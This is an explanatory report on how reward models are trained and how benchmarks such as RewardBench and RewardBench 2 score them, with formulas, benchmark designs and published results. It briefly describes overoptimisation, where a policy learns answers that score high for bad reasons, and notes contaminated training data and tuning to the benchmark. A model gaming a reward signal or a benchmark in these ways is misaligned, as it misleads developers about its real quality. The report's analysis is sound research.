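# Reward-Model Benchmarks and Whether Scaling Base Models Is Enough

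## What a reward model is and how it is used

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's answers to a prompt. Developers use the scores in post-training, the stage after pretraining that turns a text-predicting network into a usable assistant. They keep the high-scoring answers or train the language model to produce more like them. They build nearly every reward model from an existing language model, called its base model, so one might expect reward models to become accurate with little extra work as base models get larger and stronger. Much of the evidence on whether this happens comes from benchmarks such as RewardBench, which measure how often a reward model scores a better answer above a worse one.

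Post-training needs a score because pretraining does not train a model to be helpful. A model that has only been pretrained predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of internet text, and the most likely continuation of a question is often not a helpful answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that making a model larger was not enough to fix this. Their raters preferred the outputs of InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

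For some tasks, a short program can score an answer by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running code against tests. But the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that most real-world tasks allow no such check. For example, there is no formula for a tactful email, but people can usually tell which of two emails is more tactful. A reward model generalises from many such comparisons to answers that nobody has compared.

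### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two answers, with the better answer labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The labeller picks an answer that names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, over one about light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff".

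Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers ask for comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The label is only relative, so if both answers in a pair are wrong, the "chosen" one is just the less wrong of the two.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36 pairs, and the dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on their rankings agreed with them about as often, at 72.4%. For labellers whose rankings were not in the training data, the figure fell to 69.6%.

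Human labels are expensive. Lambert puts a small contract with a data vendor at around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and expects the buyer to throw some of the early batches away. Many teams therefore get their pairs elsewhere:

- A language model can do the labelling. The Tulu preference mixture, which comes up repeatedly in research on open models, holds 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o judged.
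- Some pairs need no judge at all. A developer asks for a poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with "g", asks again without the constraint, and labels the poem that obeys it "chosen".
- Existing behaviour can stand in for a label, as when a dataset of short stories treats the one with more Reddit votes as the better.

To turn pairs into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a number r, and the gap between two numbers fixes the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

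P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.0. The gap is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the model implies a 73% chance that a labeller prefers A. Training adjusts the network to make the labels it has seen as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss on each pair:

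loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. The correction to the score gap is also larger when the labeller chose B, because it is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected response (0.73 if B was chosen, 0.27 if A was). Equal scores give each response a probability of 0.5 and a loss of about 0.69.

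The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a score of 5 on one prompt need not mean the same as a score of 5 on another. The model also assumes that a single number per answer is enough, which rules out circular preferences and treats disagreement between labellers as noise around one shared ranking. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation rather than a law of nature.

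### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use is best-of-N, which changes no model weights. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used this method in its tests of reward models, with 16 answers per prompt.

Data filtering goes a step further by training the language model on the highest-scoring answers. In rejection sampling, a common version, a developer draws perhaps 10 to 30 answers for each prompt, keeps the best one, and fine-tunes the model on the kept answers as if they were human demonstrations. The arbitrary zero point of the scores does not affect which answer is best for each prompt, but it matters if the developer instead keeps the top answers across all prompts. That favours prompts on which every answer scores high, and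 these tend to be the easy ones.

Reinforcement learning puts the reward model inside the training loop. The language model in training, called the policy, answers a prompt; the reward model scores the answer; the algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more probable. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) does this in small steps. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to the same prompt and rewards each according to how far it lies above or below the group's average. In the standard setup the policy maximises

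average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where the reference is the model that the policy started as, the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it trained on. Without it the policy tends to drift toward answers that score high for bad reasons, a problem known as overoptimisation.

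These uses require different things from a reward model. In best-of-N, the reward model only has to rank the right answer first in a short list, and the model that generates the list doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, the size of each score matters as well as the order, and the answers change as the policy does.

### Scalar heads, implicit rewards and generative judges

Most of the reward models described so far are scalar reward models. To build one, a developer replaces a language model's final layer, which outputs probabilities for the next token, with a small linear layer (a "head") that outputs one number after the network has read the whole answer. The layers below the head start with the base model's weights, and training with the Bradley–Terry loss then adjusts them.

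DPO (direct preference optimisation) does without the separate network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the KL-penalised objective above and worked out which policy would maximise it for a given reward r. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer y to a prompt x by e^(r/β), then divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives

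r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and hopeless to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry loss uses nothing except that difference. A developer can therefore put the log-ratios straight into the loss and train the policy on preference pairs with no reward model and no reinforcement learning.

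The trained policy also serves as an implicit reward model. An answer's score is based on how its probability under the policy compares with its probability under the reference. With β at 0.1, an answer that DPO has made about 22,000 times more probable (e^10) has an implicit reward 1.0 higher than an answer whose probability did not change, which again implies a 73% chance of being preferred. Small changes at each of several hundred tokens can multiply to a factor this large.

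Implicit rewards are convenient for anyone who has a DPO model and has kept its reference model, but they tend to be less accurate. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) treats it as established that they often generalise worse than reward models with a head, and tries to explain why. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the DPO version of Tulu 3 8B averaged 55.4%, while a scalar reward model from the same Llama 3.1 8B family averaged 64.7%. The two were trained on different preference data, so the gap is not entirely due to the type of reward model.

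A generative judge is a language model that gives its verdict as text. In the simplest case, a developer prompts an off-the-shelf model to compare two answers and finish with "A", "B" or a tie. Developers can also train the judge on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) distinguishes answer-only judges, which output the verdict immediately, from thinking judges, which write out their reasoning first. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, gives each a helpfulness score, and then ranks them. It compares every pair of answers that the policy sampled for a prompt, and the combined scores provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

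*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models. It uses rule-based checks where a task allows them. For other tasks, the policy itself judges responses using rubrics (written lists of criteria), and reinforcement learning trains it to judge and to answer at the same time.

### What "scaling the base model" can mean

In that last design, the reward model and the policy necessarily grow together, but usually their sizes are chosen separately. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. This report concerns the reward model, and "scaling" its base model can mean three different changes.

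One way to scale a base model is to add parameters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) isolates the effect of parameter count fairly well by training scalar reward models from Qwen3 base models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, all on labels from the same source.

Another is better pretraining, which doesn't require a larger model. Before post-training, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scores higher on most of the developers' tests than its predecessor DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion. The developers credit the architecture, cleaner data and better optimisation.

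The base model may also have had better post-training before reward-model training. Malik and colleagues built reward models from Llama 3.1 8B, which has only been pretrained, and from several post-trained versions of it, so size and pretraining were the same throughout. All the post-trained versions made better reward models than the original, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct made the best.

A new model release typically brings a larger model, better pretraining and better post-training all at once, so if a reward model built on it gets a higher benchmark score, we can't tell which one helped. Even models of nearly equal size, such as Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, differ in both pretraining and post-training.

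A developer can also improve a reward model without changing its base model. One way is to collect more preference pairs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* varies their number from 600 to 300,000 separately from model size. Another is to change the training recipe, meaning the mixture of pairs, the loss, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Finally, the reward model can spend more computation on each answer, by reasoning before the verdict or by taking a majority vote over several verdicts. This last option doesn't change the weights, but it requires extra computation every time the model scores an answer.

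The distinction between base model and preference data is not always clear, because the base model may already have been trained on preferences. Two of the starting points that Malik and colleagues tried had already been trained with DPO on preference pairs, and one of these had then been trained with reinforcement learning. Those pairs affect any reward model built from either starting point, but its developer would attribute the gain to a better base model. Anyone who claims that scaling base models is enough should therefore say whether scaling includes post-training on preferences.

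Some researchers expect reward models to improve as base models do, because judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing one. Malik and colleagues found that larger reward models were more accurate and thought this unsurprising for that reason. Others think that once the base model is reasonably good, the quality of the preference pairs and the care taken in fitting them determine the result. Still others put more weight on reasoning at scoring time, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative judges generalised better than Bradley–Terry models. Another objection is that a stronger base model may predict a given group's choices more accurately but cannot settle whose choices, or which criteria, the score should follow. Some researchers also doubt that benchmark accuracy is the right thing to improve, since Raychev and colleagues found that the more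 accurate of two judges often trained the worse policy.

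## How RewardBench and RewardBench 2 score a reward model

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is informative only if the test's labels are correct. Before 2024, developers mostly tested new reward models on response pairs left over from older preference datasets, where each label records which response a labeller preferred. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put the accuracy ceiling on such tests at 60 to 70% because labellers often disagree. Several popular newer datasets had no test set.

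The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2) published *RewardBench* on 20 March 2024, when few systematic evaluations of reward models existed. Each item is a preference pair in which the chosen answer is meant to be better for a reason that people can check, such as a bug or a false statement in the rejected one. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher. Random guessing gets half the items right on average.

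### The sections of RewardBench and their weights

The core of the benchmark is 2,985 of these pairs in four sections.

| Section | Items | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a strong chat model, or with a high rating | From a weaker model, or with a low rating |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Usually looks as good but misses the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or helps with a harmless one | Does the opposite |
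| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or a reference solution in maths | Code with a bug, or a wrong solution |

Most of the Chat items come from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. Their labels depend largely on which model wrote each answer. One subset, for example, pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, an early and much weaker chat model. The remaining Chat items come from MT Bench, where a language model had rated answers from 1 to 10. RewardBench pairs answers rated 9 or 10 with answers rated 5 or lower. In Reasoning, 984 items are programming tasks in six languages, and the correct and buggy versions often differ by only one or two tokens. The other 447 are maths problems.

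The Safety category tests whether a reward model favors refusing too little or too much. Most of its prompts call for a refusal, but 250 are harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as how to kill a computer process. UltraRM-13B scored the helpful reply higher on 94.8% of those harmless questions, but scored the refusal higher on only 18% of the dangerous requests. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the opposite problem, scoring 41.6% on the harmless questions and 93% on the dangerous requests.

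Every item within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety has equal weight. In Reasoning, Lambert and colleagues gave maths as much weight as code, although it has fewer than half as many items. They also added a fifth section, Prior Sets, with about 17,200 pairs from four older preference datasets. It has half the weight of the others because its labels are noisy and its tasks poorly defined. The half weight also limits how much a developer can gain by training on the public training sets that go with those test sets. The final score is

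(Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + 0.5 × Prior Sets) / 4.5

The final score for ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the best open model in the paper, is (96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0. Because the four core sections have equal weight regardless of size, one Chat item changes the final score more than five times as much as one code item.

### Why Chat Hard is hard

Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9 on Chat and 57.2 on Chat Hard. Of the 456 Chat Hard items, 319 come from the adversarial part of LLMBar, a test set designed to mislead generative judges. In Neighbor, its largest adversarial subset, the rejected answer is a decent response to a similar but different instruction.

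Malik and colleagues later used the same technique in RewardBench 2. In one item, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The chosen answer sets out the arguments on each side. One rejected answer covers the effect of the bombings on post-war international relations, another the long-term environmental damage, and a third the shift in American public opinion. All three are fluent and about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but none answers the question. A reward model has to be sensitive to exactly what the prompt asked to get this item right, because one that mostly picks up on polish and topic has no basis for scoring the rejected answers lower.

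Length makes the LLMBar items harder still. Rejected answers in the Neighbor subset average 712 characters, against 287 for the chosen ones. Starling-RM-34B got 91% of LLMBar's ordinary items right but only 31.3% of the Neighbor items. That is well below guessing, so something about the rejected answers was raising their scores. On another adversarial subset, where chosen and rejected answers are about equally long, it got 76.6%. This pattern fits a bias toward long answers, though the subsets differ in other ways too. Such a bias would go unnoticed or even help in Chat, because in the two subsets that supply 195 of its 358 items, the chosen answer is on average at least three times as long as the rejected one.

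### Past 90% within seven months

*HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a score of 94.1 for a reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the best of more than 140 models on 1 October 2024. The jump from 89.0 probably overstates the progress, because the two scores seem to come from different formulas. None of the 20 leading open models in the original paper scored above 75.3 on Prior Sets, and a model with a score like that would need to average over 96 on the other four sections to reach 94.1 overall. The 94.1 is therefore very likely an average of the four core sections alone, and ArmoRM already scored 90.8 by that measure.

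Scores kept rising anyway. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects benchmark results, lists 97.8 for a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of scalar reward models from 2025. That leaves very little room to tell good reward models apart. Ai2 has since frozen the leaderboard and warned that many of the top models had been trained on accidentally contaminated data.

### How Ai2 built RewardBench 2

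Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in June 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are questions that real users had put to chatbots, taken from a then-unreleased part of the WildChat collection. The original RewardBench had mostly reused prompts from tests that developers also run on finished language models. This overlap can make a benchmark seem better at predicting a policy's results on those tests than it is, because both are partly measuring performance on the same prompts. Malik and colleagues compared the new prompts with twenty widely used evaluations and made sure that none overlapped.

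RewardBench 2 draws most of its answers from a pool of 20 language models. The paper found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, so answers from only one or two models would have favoured some reward models over others.

In five of the six domains, every prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones:

- Factuality (475 prompts). Some of the wrong answers contain ordinary model mistakes. Others come from models with instructions to slip in subtle errors, and one such answer adds a "bat-smacking bonus" to the rules of Test cricket. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of each four. The team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. Reward models had more trouble with the ordinary mistakes than with the planted ones.
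- Precise instruction following, or Precise IF (160 prompts). Each prompt carries a constraint that a short program can check, such as avoiding the letter "u". One answer obeys it and three don't. All four come from the same language model, since otherwise an item could set a poor answer that obeys against an excellent one that doesn't, and it isn't obvious which of those ought to win.
- Math (183 prompts). Several models answered each question five times, and a majority vote supplied the reference answer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct checked the answers against it. Rounding, units and long-form answers made this step unreliable, so people verified every item.
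- Safety (450 prompts). The prompts come from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should decline a request. GPT-4o graded the answers with written rubrics, and people verified every item. The team left out contested categories, such as requests that treat the model as a person. Some remaining items are still open to argument: in one, the correct response is to refuse instructions for building a homemade tattoo gun.
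- Focus (495 prompts). This is the domain with the atomic bomb question. A language model rewrote each user's prompt slightly, and the answers to the rewritten prompts became the wrong answers. Here people checked that the method worked but did not check every item.

On RewardBench 2, a reward model must score the correct answer above all three others, so random guessing gets 25%. The final score is the average of the six domain scores, so each prompt counts for more in a small domain than in a large one. For example, a Focus prompt has about a third of the weight of a Precise IF prompt.

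Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for generative judges. One asks the judge to pick the best of the four answers, and the other asks it to rate each answer separately from 1 to 10. Judges often give several answers the same rating, so a two-way tie for first place earns half a point, a three-way tie a third and a four-way tie a quarter. The leaderboard shows the higher of the two prompts' scores, which slightly favours judges over scalar reward models, which get only one attempt.

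### The Ties domain

Each of the 102 prompts in Ties has several correct answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one and give the correct answers similar scores.

The domain score is a weighted combination of two tests. Let C be the set of correct answers to a prompt and W the set of wrong ones. For accuracy, the lowest-scoring correct answer must beat the highest-scoring wrong one:

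min r(C) > max r(W)

The margin test asks whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones:

min r(C) − max r(W) > max r(C) − min r(C)

Ignoring the other colours, suppose a reward model scores "red" at 3.0, "green" at 2.6 and "brown" at 1.0. The gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the wrong one is 1.6, and the spread among right answers is 0.4, so the model passes both tests. If the scores were instead 5.0, 2.0 and 1.5, the model would still pass the accuracy test, but it would fail the margin test because the gap of 0.5 is smaller than the spread of 3.0.

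Failing on margin would do no harm in best-of-N, where any correct answer is good enough, but it could in reinforcement learning. With the second set of scores, a policy's reward rises six times as much when it switches from "green" to "red" as when it switches from "brown" to "green". Most of the training signal would therefore push the policy to always answer "red", reducing the variety of its correct answers while only weakly encouraging correctness.

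This is the only part of either benchmark that uses the size of the scores as well as their order. Generative judges that rate from 1 to 10 are at some disadvantage here, because whole-number ratings can't differ by less than one point.

### How much of the 20-point drop comes from the format

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Harder questions are one explanation, but using four answers per question instead of two would lower scores even if each comparison were as easy as before.

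If a reward model ranks the correct answer above any given wrong answer 90% of the time, and the comparisons are independent, it would rank the correct answer above all three wrong answers on 0.9³ = 72.9% of items. The two extra comparisons alone would lower its score by about 17 points.

The three comparisons in an item are not independent, because they all involve the same correct answer. If that answer happens to get a high score, it tends to win all three. A model that scores at random wins each comparison half the time, so it would win 0.5³ = 12.5% of the items if the comparisons were independent, but it wins 25%. Without assuming independence, a model with 90% accuracy on each comparison wins between 70% of the items (if no two errors fall on the same item) and 90% (if the errors always fall together).

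Malik and colleagues report scores on both benchmarks for 17 reward models they trained. One model, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 88.9 on RewardBench and 72.6 on RewardBench 2. The cube of its RewardBench score is 70.3%. For 14 of the 17 models, the RewardBench 2 score is higher than the cube of the RewardBench score, and for the other three it is less than two points lower. So for these models the format could account for the whole drop. This is only a rough check, because the two benchmarks cover different domains and Ties has its own scoring rule.

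Cubing a model's RewardBench accuracy predicts its RewardBench 2 score less well at the top of the leaderboard. The Skywork model that scores 97.8 on RewardBench scores 86.5 on RewardBench 2, according to Wizwand, while cubing gives 93.5. The seven-point gap could mean that the new material is harder for the best models or that the old score was inflated. Malik and colleagues lean toward some inflation. They found that scores on the two benchmarks correlated less closely for other developers' models than for their own models, which they read as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to RewardBench.

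### Leading scores in 2025

The table has a selection of the scores that Malik and colleagues published.

| Model | Average | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Ties | Math | Precise IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| LMUnit, on Qwen 2.5 72B (judge) | 82.1 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
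| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 |
| Ai2's model on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 76.1 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 69.9 | 41.9 |

The top-scoring model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, is one of the smallest on the list. It has 8 billion parameters and beats Ai2's 70-billion-parameter model by eight points, after training on a far larger preference dataset (26 million curated pairs). A small base model can therefore reach the top score, but the comparison doesn't show that size is unimportant, because the two models also differ in data and training recipe.

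Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 12 points higher than Skywork in Math and 18 points lower in Focus. A strong general model has a clear advantage in Math because the domain draws on the ability to solve the problem. Focus depends on noticing when a good-looking answer addresses the wrong question, which preference training seems to teach well. All five models score lowest in Precise IF, even though a few lines of code can check each item.

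### Scores in 2026

*PoEM* (September 2026) used Skywork's model, which had scored 84.1 more than a year earlier, as the large reward model in its experiments.

Judges built on newer open models have caught up with Skywork's model. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got 81.1 from Qwen3.5-27B with an ordinary judging prompt, against 64.9 for GPT-4o. The score rose to 85.0 when they gave the model a written judging procedure and a library of rubrics, checklists and tools to consult when needed. Extra evidence for each item raised it to 86.0, but the standard benchmark doesn't supply such evidence, so 85.0 is the fairer comparison with Skywork's score. When they pasted the general resources into the prompt instead, the score fell to 77.7.

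Proprietary frontier models do less well with a bare prompt. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate each answer once from 1 to 10, with reasoning switched off. The models scored 71.7% and 72.3%, partly because the ratings were coarse. GPT-5.4 tied on about one item in five, and Lail and Markham counted every tie as an error. The official rules give partial credit for ties, which could raise scores by up to ten points.

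Averaging eight ratings per answer broke most of the ties. This and one extra sentence about what to look for in the domain raised the two models to 83.6% and 83.4%. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest with the same two changes, at 85.8%.

Haiku's 85.8% isn't directly comparable to Skywork's 84.1%, because the two are different kinds of average. For the 85.8%, Lail and Markham left out Ties and weighted every prompt equally, so the difficult Precise IF domain, which has about 160 prompts, hardly affects the total. Averaged the same way, Skywork's published domain scores come to 89.2%. If the five domains are weighted equally instead, the two models are nearly equal, with Haiku at 84.0% and Skywork at 84.7%. Haiku was helped by a hint about the domain but might have done better still with reasoning, so the comparison could shift in either direction.

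The same problem affects other published comparisons. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports that written rubrics raised a Qwen3-32B judge from 75.6 to 82.3, and Chen and colleagues list the 82.3 next to Skywork's 84.1. But the judge's totals match an average over prompts. If we average the six domain scores equally, as RewardBench 2 requires, the judge goes from 70.9 to 79.4, and half of that gain comes from Ties. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits Ties and sets aside 500 of the remaining prompts to develop its method. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has its judge compare the correct answer with each wrong one, in both orders, and counts a win only if the correct answer beats them all. A difference of two or three points between papers may therefore be due entirely to how each paper computes its score.

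The current highest score is unclear. Wizwand lists 86.5 for the Skywork version mentioned above and a top accuracy of 92.1, but it doesn't name the system or method behind the 92.1. Most traceable results from 2026 are in the mid-80s or below. An undated entry in a Stanford database of benchmark results covers 188 models and systems and marks RewardBench 2 as not yet saturated.

Two systems with similar averages can also have very different weaknesses. The judge with learned rubrics in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) scores 81.9 on Precise IF and 72.4 on Safety, while Skywork scores 64.1 and 96.7. A developer who trained a policy with the judge instead of Skywork would therefore get better checks on instruction following but much worse checks on refusals.

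## What other benchmarks test and how far the scores can be trusted

RewardBench and RewardBench 2 mostly test correctness, using rejected answers with faults that people can check. Other benchmarks test agreement with labels that record which answer a person or a language model preferred. The two kinds of label can differ because an answer with the correct final result may be harder to read than the alternative, as Cao, Liu and colleagues point out in *JudgeProfile* (2026).

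### Tests of correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models judge answers on substance rather than style. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer, so a reward model can't tell them apart by the writer's general style. The wrong answer contains a planted factual error or is a failed attempt at the same maths or coding problem. In one example, the right answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, higher than the right answer's.

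Every answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three, the styles match ("normal"), in three the right answer has the richer style ("easy"), and in three the wrong answer does ("hard"). The model with the best average in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard maths comparisons it scored 28.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

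Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which is more than 40 times as large, scored higher on the hard comparisons (56.1%) but slightly lower on average (69.5% against 70.1%). A model that scores well on hard comparisons may still be biased by style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a DPO model, scored 69.4% on hard comparisons but only 57.5% on easy ones, so it probably tended to rate plain, short answers higher.

Results on RM-Bench also go against the general finding that implicit rewards are less accurate. For each of four preference datasets, Liu and colleagues found that a DPO model scored 2 to 5 points higher than a scalar reward model trained on the same data.

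Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from harder questions. They had GPT-4o answer exam, puzzle, maths and coding questions several times each and kept only those it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, reasoning that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This gave 350 pairs of right and wrong answers, and a second set has 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). GPT-4o did slightly better than guessing on the original set, and the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports scores of 59–64% for reward models. With 350 pairs, the margin of error is about five points either way, so the ranking of models within that range means little.

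The scoring rule also makes JudgeBench percentages hard to compare across types of reward model. A generative judge is tested on each pair twice, with the order swapped, and gets no credit if its verdicts conflict. A judge that guessed independently each time would get 25%. A scalar reward model's scores don't depend on the order, so guessing would get 50%.

The correctness half of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) works similarly but with more answers. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took questions from five public tests of knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following. They sampled 32 answers per question from each of four models, so the errors are ones that models make naturally. They then dropped most questions that were nearly always answered correctly or nearly always answered wrongly. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B,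 picked the right answer in 69% of pairs overall but only 59% on GPQA, the science test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 68% with one judging prompt and 59% with another, a difference as large as many of the gaps between models.

Two other benchmarks alter RewardBench. *reWordBench* (2025) changes the inputs in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better. Sometimes a language model paraphrases the prompt and the answers. Other times a program swaps, inserts, deletes or replaces characters at the rate of real typos, including slips to a neighbouring key, as *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes. The *reWordBench* team found that all the top RewardBench models it tested were brittle under such small changes. The team checked only a small number of paraphrases by hand, so some may have changed the meaning, but that can't explain errors caused by typos.

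M-RewardBench translates RewardBench's prompts into other languages to test whether a reward model's judgements still hold. A high score on the English original does not guarantee that they do.

### Tests of preference

The other half of PPE consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The votes come from 6,120 people, and about 45% are on prompts in languages other than English. Excluding ties, Athene-RM-70B matched 66.6% of the votes and GPT-4o matched 67.7%.

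In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used a language model instead of voters to judge the answers. They collected about 3,200 prompts from real users, covering 37 kinds of request for help and 12 kinds of harmful request, and had 14 models answer them. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo listed five features of a good answer and scored every answer on a five-point scale. They paired answers whose scores differed by less than 2.5 points, leaving out ties. The benchmark has over 18,000 pairs, plus lists in which a reward model must rank one good answer above several worse ones.

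GPT-4o scored highest on RMB at 73.8%, compared with 71.2% for the best scalar reward model, Starling-RM-34B. GPT-4o may have had some advantage because a model from the same developer supplied the labels. Zhou and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.57 between helpfulness and harmlessness rankings among the top ten models, and concluded that the two goals conflict. But looking only at top models can by itself produce a negative correlation, because a model weak on one goal gets into the top ten only if it is strong on the other. Across all 19 models in their results, the correlation between the two scores is about +0.77.

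*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, March 2026) tests reward models on answers that average about 3,000 tokens. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria and scored the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed that the chosen answer beat three rejected ones. The maths items instead pair a verifiably right solution with a wrong one. On these pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 90.2%, while most scalar reward models got around 70%.

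Huang and colleagues also planted false or harmful statements at different points in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o missed more of them as answers got longer, especially statements in the middle. A scalar Skywork model was less affected by length but caught errors near the end more often than earlier ones.

The 3-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 has the top score on Long-form RewardBench, 74.9%. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 71.5%, although it leads the smaller one by nine points on RewardBench 2. One reason for caution is that Huang and colleagues list a RewardBench 2 score of 74.5 for the larger model, while Malik and colleagues list 84.1, so there may be an error in the run or the table.

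The standard for a better answer also varies between preference benchmarks. Cao and colleagues found that wordier answers tended to win in Nectar, a popular preference dataset, but lose in one part of PPE.

### Images, agents and specialist fields

Other benchmarks cover material that general ones leave out. VL-RewardBench tests how well models judge answers about images, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). AgentRewardBench (2025) tests automatic judges on the sequences of actions that web agents take. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) compares scalar reward models with prompted and fine-tuned judges on legal answers, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can follow one user's tastes.

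### Label errors and disagreement

Zhou and colleagues asked three people to compare answers from a sample of RMB and RewardBench pairs. On helpfulness, the human choices matched 75.4% of RMB's labels, 74.8% of RewardBench's, and 72.4% of Chat Hard's. Some of the mismatches may be human mistakes rather than wrong labels, because Chat Hard's rejected answers are meant to look good and can fool people in a hurry. The same level of disagreement is a bigger problem for RMB, which has no independent standard of correctness, because a reward model that disagrees with GPT-4 Turbo's label may agree with most people.

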